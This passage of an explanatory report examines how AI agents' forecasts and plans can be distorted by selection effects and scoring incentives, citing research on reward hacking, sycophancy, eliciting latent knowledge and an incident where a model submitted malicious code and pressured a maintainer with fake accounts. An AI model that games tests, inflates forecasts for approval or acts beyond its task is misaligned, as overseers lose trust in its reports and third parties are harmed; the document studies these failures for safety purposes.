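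Augmented IPW reduces the variance by starting from the model's predictions and correcting them with the errors observed in the matching cases. If the probabilities are right, the estimate remains unbiased even when the model is poor. Another approach is to choose a policy that later evidence can test. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), by the same three researchers, shows that the policy with the best chance of a statistically significant improvement stays close to past practice. By the same logic, a migration plan unlike anything the hospital has tried is the hardest to check against its records.

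The researchers who had proposed refugee matching responded with new estimates from real data. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, applied IPW and augmented IPW to historical assignments that they consider close to random. Using the original data and assignments, where 33.7% of refugees had found work, they obtained these results:

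| Method | Estimated gain in employment (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model-based evaluation | 13.2 | Not given |
| IPW | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Augmented IPW | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Augmented IPW with location-specific weights | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

Bansak and colleagues' estimates ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points across all versions of their analysis, including those using newer data, and most were statistically significant. They conclude that the optimizer's curse did not produce the original gains. They suggest that their models may have understated the differences between locations, which would offset the bias.

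Every estimate was positive, which is good evidence that matching has some benefit. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the intervals include gains of half or twice the original figure. The estimates also share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate studies would be. Bastani and colleagues did not claim that matching fails, but their simulation shows that model-based evaluation can show a large gain when there is none, so such an evaluation can't establish on its own whether matching works.

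### Agents that revise until the score improves

An agent may also revise one plan repeatedly and keep each change that improves its score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies this with Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions and scored them on a small set of test questions that was reused every round. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 other questions not used for selection.

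After 20 rounds with 16 test questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the 600 others. With 256 test questions, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. The problem was clearer when the starting instruction was already good. In the planned runs of a newer model with 16 questions, the reported gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that reusing benchmark questions while searching for a better prompt can overstate the winning prompt's performance on new data.

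Picking the best of four versions is only part of the cause. After the first round, most rewrites made the instruction worse, and the harmful ones that were kept had lucky scores. Hu and Tang calculate the effect for a change that has no competing alternatives and lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the measurement error. About 16% of such changes will look like improvements, and the scores of those that do will be too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. A fixed approval threshold has a similar effect. If the data manager approves only plans with forecasts above 95%, random errors will inflate the approved forecasts even if the agent submits one plan at a time.

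Hu and Tang tested stricter rules for accepting a change:

- *Greedy* acceptance keeps the best new version if it scores any higher than the current one.
- The *McNemar test* keeps it only if the improvement would be unlikely to arise by chance.
- *Select-then-confirm* chooses the best version on half the questions and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half.
- The *Bayes gate* shrinks the measured gain, using a prior from an earlier pilot, and requires both the original and the corrected gain to be positive.

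The table gives the true gains in percentage points after 20 rounds with 16 test questions. The two models have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Rule | Sorting questions, small model | Sorting questions, larger model | Sorting bank queries, small model | School mathematics, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
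| Bayes gate | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance overall. Requiring the McNemar test lost much of the available gain because 16 questions rarely provide enough evidence to pass it. Hu and Tang suggest that greedy acceptance may become stricter by itself when a loop reuses its questions, because the current version already has a lucky score that a new version must beat.

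*PACE* (2026) offers another test, which examines questions one at a time until the evidence is strong enough. It accepted no false improvements in the paper's own experiments. Hu and Tang note that the test's guarantee covers one fixed candidate on fresh questions, so the guarantee doesn't hold if someone first chooses the best of several candidates or reuses the questions.

Testing the final version on new questions gave a much more accurate estimate of the true gain than the loop's own data did. With 16 selection questions, the loops' measured gains were 10.8 points too high on average, and the typical error (root mean square) was 15.5 points. Shrinking the gains with the loop's own data removed almost all of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points, because shrinking can't correct an error that all the versions share. Scoring only the starting and final versions on 64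 new questions removed the bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search used. These experiments involved instructions for fairly small models, so the numbers may differ for agents that plan long tasks.

### Recording the search and testing the winner again

The hospital should require the agent to log every plan it considered, with its forecast, including earlier drafts and repeated forecasts of the same plan. It needs the plans as well as their number because the correction depends on how much their true chances of success differ. Ten wordings of the overnight copy have almost the same true chance of success, so *h* is close to zero and the average of the ten forecasts is a better guide than the highest. The hospital can be more confident in the winning plan if the ten plans really differ.

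An auditor can also use the log to estimate *h*. Suppose the forecasts for different plans have a variance of 50 squared percentage points, and repeated forecasts of the same plan have a variance of 25. Then about half of the variance is noise, and *h* is at most about 0.5. It may be lower, because repeating a forecast doesn't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. Past plans with known outcomes give a better estimate, if the hospital has enough of them.

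The most direct correction is to forecast the chosen plan again from evidence that wasn't used to choose it. In the example with ten equally good plans, the chosen plan succeeded in an average of 9.7 of its ten original rehearsals, but it would succeed in an average of eight of ten new ones. An estimate from ten new rehearsals would be imprecise, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Running 60 would reduce the standard error to about 5 points.

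The hospital should set the number of new rehearsals in advance, because an agent that keeps rehearsing until the success rate passes 95% is again selecting for luck. If the new result is poor and the agent switches to its second choice, that plan needs new rehearsals too. Another copy of the agent may share the original's errors, so its forecast can't replace these rehearsals.

The data manager should then see that the agent chose this plan as the best of ten, and that the plan succeeded in 97% of the rehearsals used to choose it and in 80% of 60 new rehearsals.

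## Rewarding a forecaster whose forecast decides the outcome

Correcting for selection isn't enough if the agent gains by misreporting. Rewarding accuracy can fail to produce honest forecasts when the forecast decides which plan someone carries out. It works for weather forecasts because they don't affect the weather.

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score is one example. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *r*, the expected Brier loss is:

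*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when *r* equals *p*. The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how unpredictable the event is, and is highest when the chance is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. A weather forecaster can't change that term, but a forecaster who influences the choice of plan can reduce it by steering the reviewer towards a plan whose result is easier to predict.

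### Two plans and one forecaster

Suppose the hospital needs to rescue old bookings from a failing disk. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 10% chance. The agent knows both probabilities. The data manager runs whichever plan has the higher forecast, and the agent's reward depends on its Brier loss for that plan.

If the agent reports both chances honestly, plan A runs and the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If it instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, plan B runs and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The agent improves its score by cutting the chance of saving the archive from 50% to 10%.

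The agent isn't penalized for the false forecast because plan A never runs. Over many such choices, plans with a 10% forecast would succeed about 10% of the time, so an auditor checking the log for calibration would find no fault.

When the agent chooses between two plans, it gains from misreporting only if the worse plan is more predictable, which means that its chance of success is lower than the better plan's chance of failure. Misreporting improves the agent's score if the plans' chances of success are 90% and 5%, but not if they are 90% and 60%.

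Refusals make the problem more common. If a refused plan counts as zero loss, an agent with a plan it thinks is 80% likely to succeed expects a loss of 0.16 if the plan runs and none if the manager refuses it. Even if the hospital averages the score over approved plans only, the agent can improve its average by persuading the manager to refuse uncertain ones.

An agent rewarded for approval has the opposite incentive, and will inflate plan A's forecast as much as approval requires. Many real reward schemes probably mix the two incentives. Suppose the hospital approves plans with a forecast of 95% or above, and the agent believes its plan has an 80% chance of success. Reporting 95% gives an expected loss of 0.16 + (0.95 − 0.80)², or about 0.18. The agent therefore gains by inflating the forecast if approval is worth more than 0.18 to it, and by having the plan refused if approval is worth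 less.

A hospital that never trains an agent can still create these incentives, for example by renewing its contract with whichever supplier has the best Brier score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition among the ways a forecaster could come to manipulate decisions, even if nobody trained it on the effects of its forecasts. A model trained only on historical data might also start manipulating them once its forecasts influence what happens.

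### Why a different accuracy score doesn't help

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no *symmetric* scoring rule can guarantee both that the reviewer chooses the best option and that the forecast for it is honest. Their result, as Hudson describes it, applies to a single forecaster and a reviewer who always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would not change the score. Such rules are attractive because nobody has to specify how good or bad each outcome is.

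Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result for reviewers who may react to forecasts in other ways. Even if every option always has some chance of being chosen, an incorrect forecast for the option carried out can score better than a correct one on an ordinary accuracy measure. This can happen if an accurate forecast would lead the reviewer to choose something hard to predict.

Rewarding a forecaster for improving on the current forecast, instead of for accuracy, creates a different version of the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. A new expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. The company will pay the expert for improving the forecast of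 whichever option it chooses.

An honest expert earns nothing, because the company chooses wind and the expert didn't change the wind forecast. If the expert instead says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and pays for the improved solar forecast, so the expert earns more by lying. A hospital that rewards a second AI model for correcting the first one's forecasts could create the same incentive.

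### Sometimes choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show how to restore honesty by giving every option some chance of being chosen. The reviewer divides the score for the chosen option by its probability of being chosen, the same weighting used earlier to evaluate refugee assignments. In the archive example, suppose the manager runs the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. The agent's expected losses are:

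| How the manager chooses and scores | Honest forecasts | Agent reports 5% for plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Always runs the plan with the higher forecast | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Runs the other plan 10% of the time | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Runs the other plan 10% of the time and weights the losses | 0.34 | 0.54 |

If the plan is chosen at random but the scores aren't weighted, the agent still does better by misreporting. With weighting, each forecast counts on average as much as it would if both plans had run, so the agent does best by reporting honestly. Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who marks only one exam question per student. If every question might be marked, and the questions less likely to be marked count for more, students have no reason to neglect any.

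The drawback is that the manager sometimes runs the worse plan, which in this example lowers the chance of saving the archive from 50% to 46%. If the manager ran the worse plan only 1% of the time, the chance would be 49.6%, but the agent's loss would be multiplied by 100 whenever that plan ran. Hudson points out that very small probabilities therefore require very large amounts of training data.

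The manager must also be willing to run a plan that looks terrible. Chen and colleagues prove that in a market of several forecasters, every option must have a real chance of being chosen, and that this also holds, with rare exceptions, for a single forecaster. They acknowledge that a promise to run a bad-looking option may not be credible. A hospital could keep that promise for small, reversible changes, but not for a plan that might lose cancer appointments.

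The method is more practical in training, where a developer can run both plans on copies of the database and score both forecasts instead of choosing one plan at random. The scores then cover only what the copies include.

An incentive to misreport doesn't always produce misreporting. Wang and Pfeiffer tested this with simple simulated forecasters in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022). In each task, the decision-maker had two urns and wanted to open one that contained mostly red balls. A forecaster drew a ball from one urn, reported a probability for each urn and earned points for improving on the previous forecast for the urn that was opened.

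When the decision-maker chose the less promising urn 10% of the time and weighted the scores, the forecasters quickly learned to report accurately. When the decision-maker always took the best forecast, most single forecasters still learned to report accurately, even though this earned them less. After drawing a red ball from one urn, some learned to lower their forecast for the other urn, which they knew nothing about. This made the decision-maker more likely to open the urn they had drawn from, where they could earn points.

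Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that strategic misreporting is hard to learn through gradual adjustments. Their forecasters had only twelve adjustable weights each, so the result is weak evidence about a language model that can reason about how it is scored. In runs where three forecasters reported in sequence, the first learned to report too high and the others corrected it. The final forecasts were fairly accurate, but the first forecaster received much more of the reward.

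### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

So far, the forecaster has cared only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a forecaster who also benefits from a particular decision. In the paper's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is too likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

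Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*, which pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The deduction cancels that gain, so only the reward for accuracy remains. The rule works even if the forecaster doesn't know in advance how the mayor will decide, but it requires the mayor to know what the forecaster would gain.

A small mistake about that gain can cause a large error in the forecast. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%, and the kickback is worth 0.05 more on the Brier scale than she has allowed for. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p*, somewhere below 40%, will report 40% whenever the penalty for doing so, (0.40 − *p*)², is less than 0.05. This holds for beliefs as low as about 18%. Even if the mayor is off by only 0.01, a forecaster who believes 31% gains by reporting 40%. Boutilier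 derives limits on this kind of misreporting and suggests making the penalty steeper near the point where the decision changes.

The model assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. This is true when forecasting rain, but not when forecasting the result of a database migration that needs approval. The size of an AI agent's stake in approval may also be unknown. A developer who deliberately rewards approval can remove that reward, but training may also have made approval valuable to the agent in ways nobody measured.

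### Paying for results

A score can avoid the impossibility result if it depends on which outcomes the reviewer wants. The simplest such score gives the forecaster a share of the resulting value. Chen and colleagues suggest this for a single expert who recommends an action, and Boeken and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) with proving that it works for forecasts of each option. If saving the archive is worth 1 and the agent receives a tenth, its expected reward is 0.05 from plan A and 0.01 from plan B. The agent now does better if the manager chooses A, and the manager never has to choose at random.

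Under this arrangement, however, the numbers can be meaningless. The agent earns as much by reporting 99% for A and 98% for B as by reporting 50% and 10%, because plan A runs either way. Given the higher numbers, the manager would choose the right plan but not prepare the backup that a 50% forecast would have prompted.

Hudson adds that the value of outcomes is often hard to specify, and the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or how honestly they report it. A similar problem arises if the agent writes the report on its own work, because it would earn its share for an archive that only appeared intact.

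Boeken and colleagues show that adding an accuracy score can make the forecast for the chosen plan honest too. Suppose the agent receives one point for success, minus its Brier loss. With honest forecasts, plan A runs and the agent expects 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points. If the agent reports 5% for A, plan B runs and the agent expects 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 points. Reporting 99% for A would also lower its expected score, by about 0.24 points.

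Too much weight on accuracy brings the original problem back. If the Brier loss is multiplied by three, the agent expects −0.25 from plan A and −0.17 from plan B, so it prefers B again. For plans that either succeed or fail, any weight up to one is safe, because the expected reward rises with the chance of success. Boeken and colleagues' general theorem requires the weight on the accuracy score (measured from 0 to 1) to be no larger than the smallest difference in expected value between any two options. The hospital would have to know that difference before it received the forecasts, which is realistic only when the options are clearly different.

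The hospital must also reward the agent for the results of refusal. Suppose the agent believes a migration has an 80% chance of success, the approval threshold is 95%, and a refusal earns nothing. Under the one-point scheme, the agent expects 0.80 − 0.18, or 0.62, points from reporting 95%, so it will inflate the forecast. If keeping the old server is worth 0.9 points and the agent receives them after a refusal, it does better by honestly reporting 80%.

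This approach works well in training when the results are easy to measure, such as whether a program runs. It is riskier for a live migration, where the worst harm may not show for months. "Success" can also be too crude a description of what the reviewer wants. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives an example in which an expert honestly forecasts four possible results of two actions:

| Result | First action | Second action |
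|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the target | 5% | 45% |
| Meets the target | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 5% | 20% |

If the decision-maker asks only about success and failure, the second action looks better, with a 75% chance of success against 70%. But its chance of major failure is four times as high, and in the paper's example, knowing this changes the decision. No scoring rule can correct the choice if the forecasts it rewards, however honest, don't separate major failures from minor ones.

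Boeken and colleagues offer another method that doesn't use values. It estimates how much of the Brier loss came from unpredictability and subtracts that part. Suppose an agent gives each of 20 similar migrations a 97% chance of success, and 16 succeed. The average Brier loss is 0.189. About 0.168 of that comes from the natural variation in events that happen 80% of the time, and the remaining 0.02 or so comes from the agent's error.

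An agent scored this way gains nothing by steering the manager towards predictable plans, but it isn't penalised for doing so either, because the forecast for the plan that doesn't run still goes unchecked. The method needs at least two outcomes for every action, and in practice many more for a stable estimate, so it suits repeated routine changes better than a single migration.

### Two forecasters in competition

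Hudson's solution is to score two or more forecasters against each other. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses. The reviewer doesn't need to choose at random or put a value on outcomes. In Hudson's main version, the reviewer chooses the best plan based on the most favourable forecast for each.

Suppose forecasters X and Y both know the true chances in the archive example. If both report 5% for plan A, plan B runs and they score equally, so each gets zero. But if Y reports the true 50%, the manager runs plan A and Y beats X by (0.50 − 0.05)², or about 0.20. X could also try to get plan B chosen by reporting 90% for it, but Y, reporting the true 10%, would then beat X by 0.64. Neither gains from making the result more predictable, because that improves both scores equally.

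Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own reports, the reviewer's preferred plan is chosen and all the forecasts for it are honest. No symmetric scoring rule without this zero-sum form can give the same guarantee, Hudson shows. Forecasts for plans that don't run are less reliable, since the forecasters have no strict incentive to get them right. The reviewer can strengthen that incentive without running a dangerous plan by choosing at random among acceptable ones.

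In Hudson's experiments, small models predicted the results of eight possible actions in an artificial environment. Hudson deliberately set up the training so that each model could increase its reward by influencing the choice of action. Models trained without competition became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply. The user's results stopped improving at the same point. With zero-sum competition, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so fastest when the model competed against a slightly different version of itself.

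This is promising for training, where a developer can easily produce two forecasts from one model. But the proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves the case of different information to future work. Copies of one model may also make the same errors. If both honestly but wrongly give plan A a 5% chance, they score equally and neither has a reason to correct the other. Using models from different companies would help only to the extent that their errors differ, and the measurements of effective judges suggest that those errors are often similar.

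Competition also doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate that comes from having a stake in the decision. Suppose X and Y both believe a plan has an 80% chance of success, the threshold for approval is 95%, and each gains 0.1 if the manager approves. X can report 95%, lose 0.02 to an honest Y and gain 0.1 from the approval. This is easier if the manager acts on the most favourable forecast, because one inflated number is enough. A hospital with a fixed threshold would be safer acting on the lower forecast, but Hudson's main proof doesn't cover that rule.

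*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats several of these remedies as interchangeable ways to score a forecast on an outcome it didn't select. The same criterion is useful for judging a simpler arrangement, in which the hospital scores the agent on rehearsals of every candidate plan. The agent then can't avoid being scored on a bad forecast by getting its plan refused.

### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

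MONA, described earlier, rewards each step by how useful the overseer expects it to be, not by its later results. It addresses *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. Farquhar and colleagues focus on multi-step hacks, where an early action makes a later one score well. An agent might first persuade the hospital to judge a migration by its row count, then use a fast copying method that loses bookings but keeps the row count the same.

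In ordinary reinforcement learning, the final reward also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. Under MONA it doesn't, so a hack that succeeds at the second step doesn't increase the agent's reward for the first. If the data manager can see that a row count is a poor test, the agent gets a low reward for proposing it, even if the test would later make the migration look successful.

In an experiment that closely resembles this case, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers rewarded it for correct tests but didn't check whether the tests covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, unseen tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, although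 both models received the same feedback on each step.

In the loan experiment, correct decisions matched the applicant's nationality every time and the direction of their cash flow only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way hid nationality in its summaries. When approval came from a direct rating of the summary, the MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and swapping the nationality didn't affect its decisions. The MONA model hid nationality only in the version described earlier, where approval depended on simulated results.

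A third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent trained to plan far ahead learned to block the camera with a box and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, which made it more likely to block the camera.

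These tests are small, and two of them have only two steps and use an older language model. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need just one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers monitor their current systems more closely before turning to MONA, which they saw mainly as preparation for much more capable systems.

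MONA's protection weakens when the overseer's foresight comes from the agent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer expect good results. Suppose the data manager rates each plan by copying the agent's forecast. An agent that believes its plan has an 80% chance of success would receive a reward of 0.80 for saying so and 0.97 for reporting 97%. MONA rewards approval and ignores later outcomes, so training would never penalise the agent when the plan failed.

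Getting the foresight from a separate AI removes that direct link, but someone has to reward the second AI. If its reward depends on predicting the recorded result, it may learn that a plan judged by row count will be recorded as a success and rate the plan highly. That forecast would be honest and accurate, but to get a useful one, the hospital would have to ask the second AI to predict the result of the records officer's comparison with the backup. The data manager would still have to judge whether that comparison covers what matters.

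## Detecting forecasts shaped to win approval

Suppose the hospital's agent gave each of 100 similar plans a 97% chance of success, and 90 succeeded. The forecasts were seven points too high, but the hospital can't tell why from the log. The agent may have lacked information, echoed what the data manager seemed to believe, or raised its numbers to win approval. The hospital needs to know which, because giving the agent more information about the database would help only with the first problem.

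### Three kinds of wrong forecast

In an *honest error*, the forecast matches the agent's information, but that information is incomplete or misleading. Agents' overconfidence about their own work may be an honest error, so even an honest agent's errors can all be in the same direction. An agent that *tells reviewers what they expect* shifts its forecast towards an opinion they have expressed or seem likely to hold, which researchers call sycophancy. An agent that *misreports to serve a goal* shifts its forecast in whichever direction benefits it, for example by winning approval.

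An auditor can tell these apart by asking for several forecasts of the same plan under different conditions. In the invented results below, the honest agent has misleading information that supports a forecast of 97%, while the other two agents have information that supports 90%.

| What the auditor tells the agent | Honest error | Tells reviewers what they expect | Misreports to win approval |
|---|---|---|---|
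| Nothing depends on the forecast, and the reviewer gives no opinion | 97% | 90% | 90% |
| Nothing depends on the forecast, and the reviewer expects success | 97% | 97% | 90% |
| Approval requires 95%, and the reviewer gives no opinion | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| Approval requires 95%, and the reviewer expects trouble | 97% | 75% | 97% |

A real agent may do all three at once. When the reviewer hopes to approve the plan, sycophancy looks just like misreporting, but the auditor can tell them apart by using the pessimistic reviewer in the last row. An opinion can also be evidence, though. If the data manager expects trouble because a contractor altered the bookings table, an honest agent should lower its forecast. The auditor should therefore attribute the opinion to someone who hasn't seen the plan or the database.

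*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses this kind of comparison on everyday moral questions. In one example, the researchers asked a model whether someone was wrong not to tip when collecting food. It answered "no" in 14 of 15 samples across three neutral wordings. When the user added that they thought the person was wrong, it answered "yes" in 4 of 5 samples. The neutral samples show how much the answer varies when nobody has expressed an opinion.

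*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a simple statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with a wrong belief an average of 63.7% of the time. The rates ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

Asking the agent to think again can also bias its answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models treat such a request as a sign that their first answer was wrong, because people who asked for another answer in training were usually unhappy with the first. If the data manager asks "Are you sure about 97%?" and the agent lowers its forecast to 88%, it may have found a mistake or may have deferred to the manager's apparent doubt. The manager could ask the same question about a few plans whose forecasts are known to be sound. If those forecasts also fall by nine points, the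 manager can't learn anything about this plan from the drop.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

These comparisons work only if the agent's forecast changes with the conditions. A harder case is an agent that has learned to report what a person would believe, whoever asks and whatever is at stake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this problem with an imaginary vault.

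An AI operates a vault's many controls to protect a diamond. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they will rate highly. The raters can't follow the actions themselves, which may be very complicated. An action that stops a thief and an action that swaps the diamond for a fake could therefore produce equally good footage and win the same approval.

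The predictor must somehow represent the swap, or it could not predict the footage so accurately. Christiano and colleagues call this *latent knowledge*, and they want the AI to report it. The obvious method is to add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in harder cases.

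Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into an answer, while a *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened, so the training data can't distinguish them. If people label some cases wrongly, training favours the human simulator because it copies their mistakes.

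In the hospital, the row count acts as the camera. If developers trained the agent to answer questions about migrations that staff had checked only by counting rows, it could learn to report what the data manager would conclude from the count. If bookings vanished but the count still matched, it would then report that none were missing, even if its own logs showed otherwise. Adding more checks would help, as more cameras would in the vault, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on people always having more sensors than the AI can fool.

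They looked for a training method that would work however capable the AI became, and rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure. These are the main proposals:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person tampers with the vault and labels the footage | The labels include tricks that an observer would miss | The reporter considers every trick a person could think of, but misses tampering based on physics that people don't know |
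| AI assistants help people learn more about the world | People can label harder cases | The predictor may learn facts far more cheaply than people can discover them, even with help |
| People adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best | People would know as much as the predictor | The best model may contain nothing that they can recognise as a diamond |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Simulating a person's whole view of the world seems complicated | A larger predictor is harder to translate, but a person is no harder to simulate |
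| Penalise slow reporters | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | The training cases may be easy enough to simulate a person quickly |
| Penalise reporters that wait for the predicted footage | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the footage | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether a theft will happen |
| Penalise reporters that would work with many predictors | A translation fits only one predictor | A simulator could memorise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
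| Penalise answers that are inconsistent across cases | A simulator treats each case separately | The reporter could learn to look consistent |

These arguments describe failures that could happen, but Christiano and colleagues didn't estimate how likely each one is in practice. They thought the penalties for slow and inconsistent reporters left the most room for progress, especially when combined. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a method for the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

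*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality while telling it how good each one is. When using the model, developers would ask for the behaviour that suits an ideal evaluator. The paper cites evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. For example, models can estimate whether their own answers are right, and researchers have found internal activity patterns that track whether a statement is true. But one of the 2021 counterexamples still seems to apply. The model could learn to satisfy a better-informed person, who would still miss anything that no person understands.

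### Evidence from models

The best-known experiment on training with human approval comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), but later work has cast serious doubt on it. The experiment used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from a model before or after training.

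Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the passages, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote simple tests. Training barely improved accuracy in any of the three set-ups, but people approved the trained models' answers more often.

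| Result | Passages, judgements of similar answers | Passages, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect (AUROC 99.3%) at finding flaws that researchers had planted, but it did no better than chance on these models.

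In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original paper's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to reward unwanted behaviour. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The detector result may be unreliable too, since it came from models trained with the same code. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the 2024 numbers are not a sound estimate of how strong the effect is. A rise in approval without a rise in correctness is still a warning sign, and the hospital can check for it each time a supplier retrains its agent.

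An accident in July 2026 provided evidence from a current model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

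In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation. The model often concluded, through invalid reasoning, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

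UK AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. If the model had attacked only because it believed no real person was involved, this should have reduced the attacks. The result counts against a simple honest error, but it doesn't prove that the model misreported its beliefs. Anthropic identifies "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the model was on the real internet, along with recklessness in pursuing a task. Biased reasoning falls between honest error and misreporting, because the agent has the evidence but draws the conclusion that lets it continue.

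An agent preparing a migration might reason that a damaged table is probably a test copy, and forecast 97%. If asked separately whether overwriting that table would lose bookings, it might correctly answer yes. The data manager should therefore ask a fresh copy of the agent, one that isn't working on the task, about harm. A correct answer still doesn't guarantee that the working agent will act on it.

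Some mismatches between words and actions also serve no purpose. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes agents that had to find a key, a door and a goal in a simple grid. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose to move that way. Walking into a wall gains the agent nothing, so confusion is a better explanation than misreporting.

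### Evidence from people who forecast for their own approval

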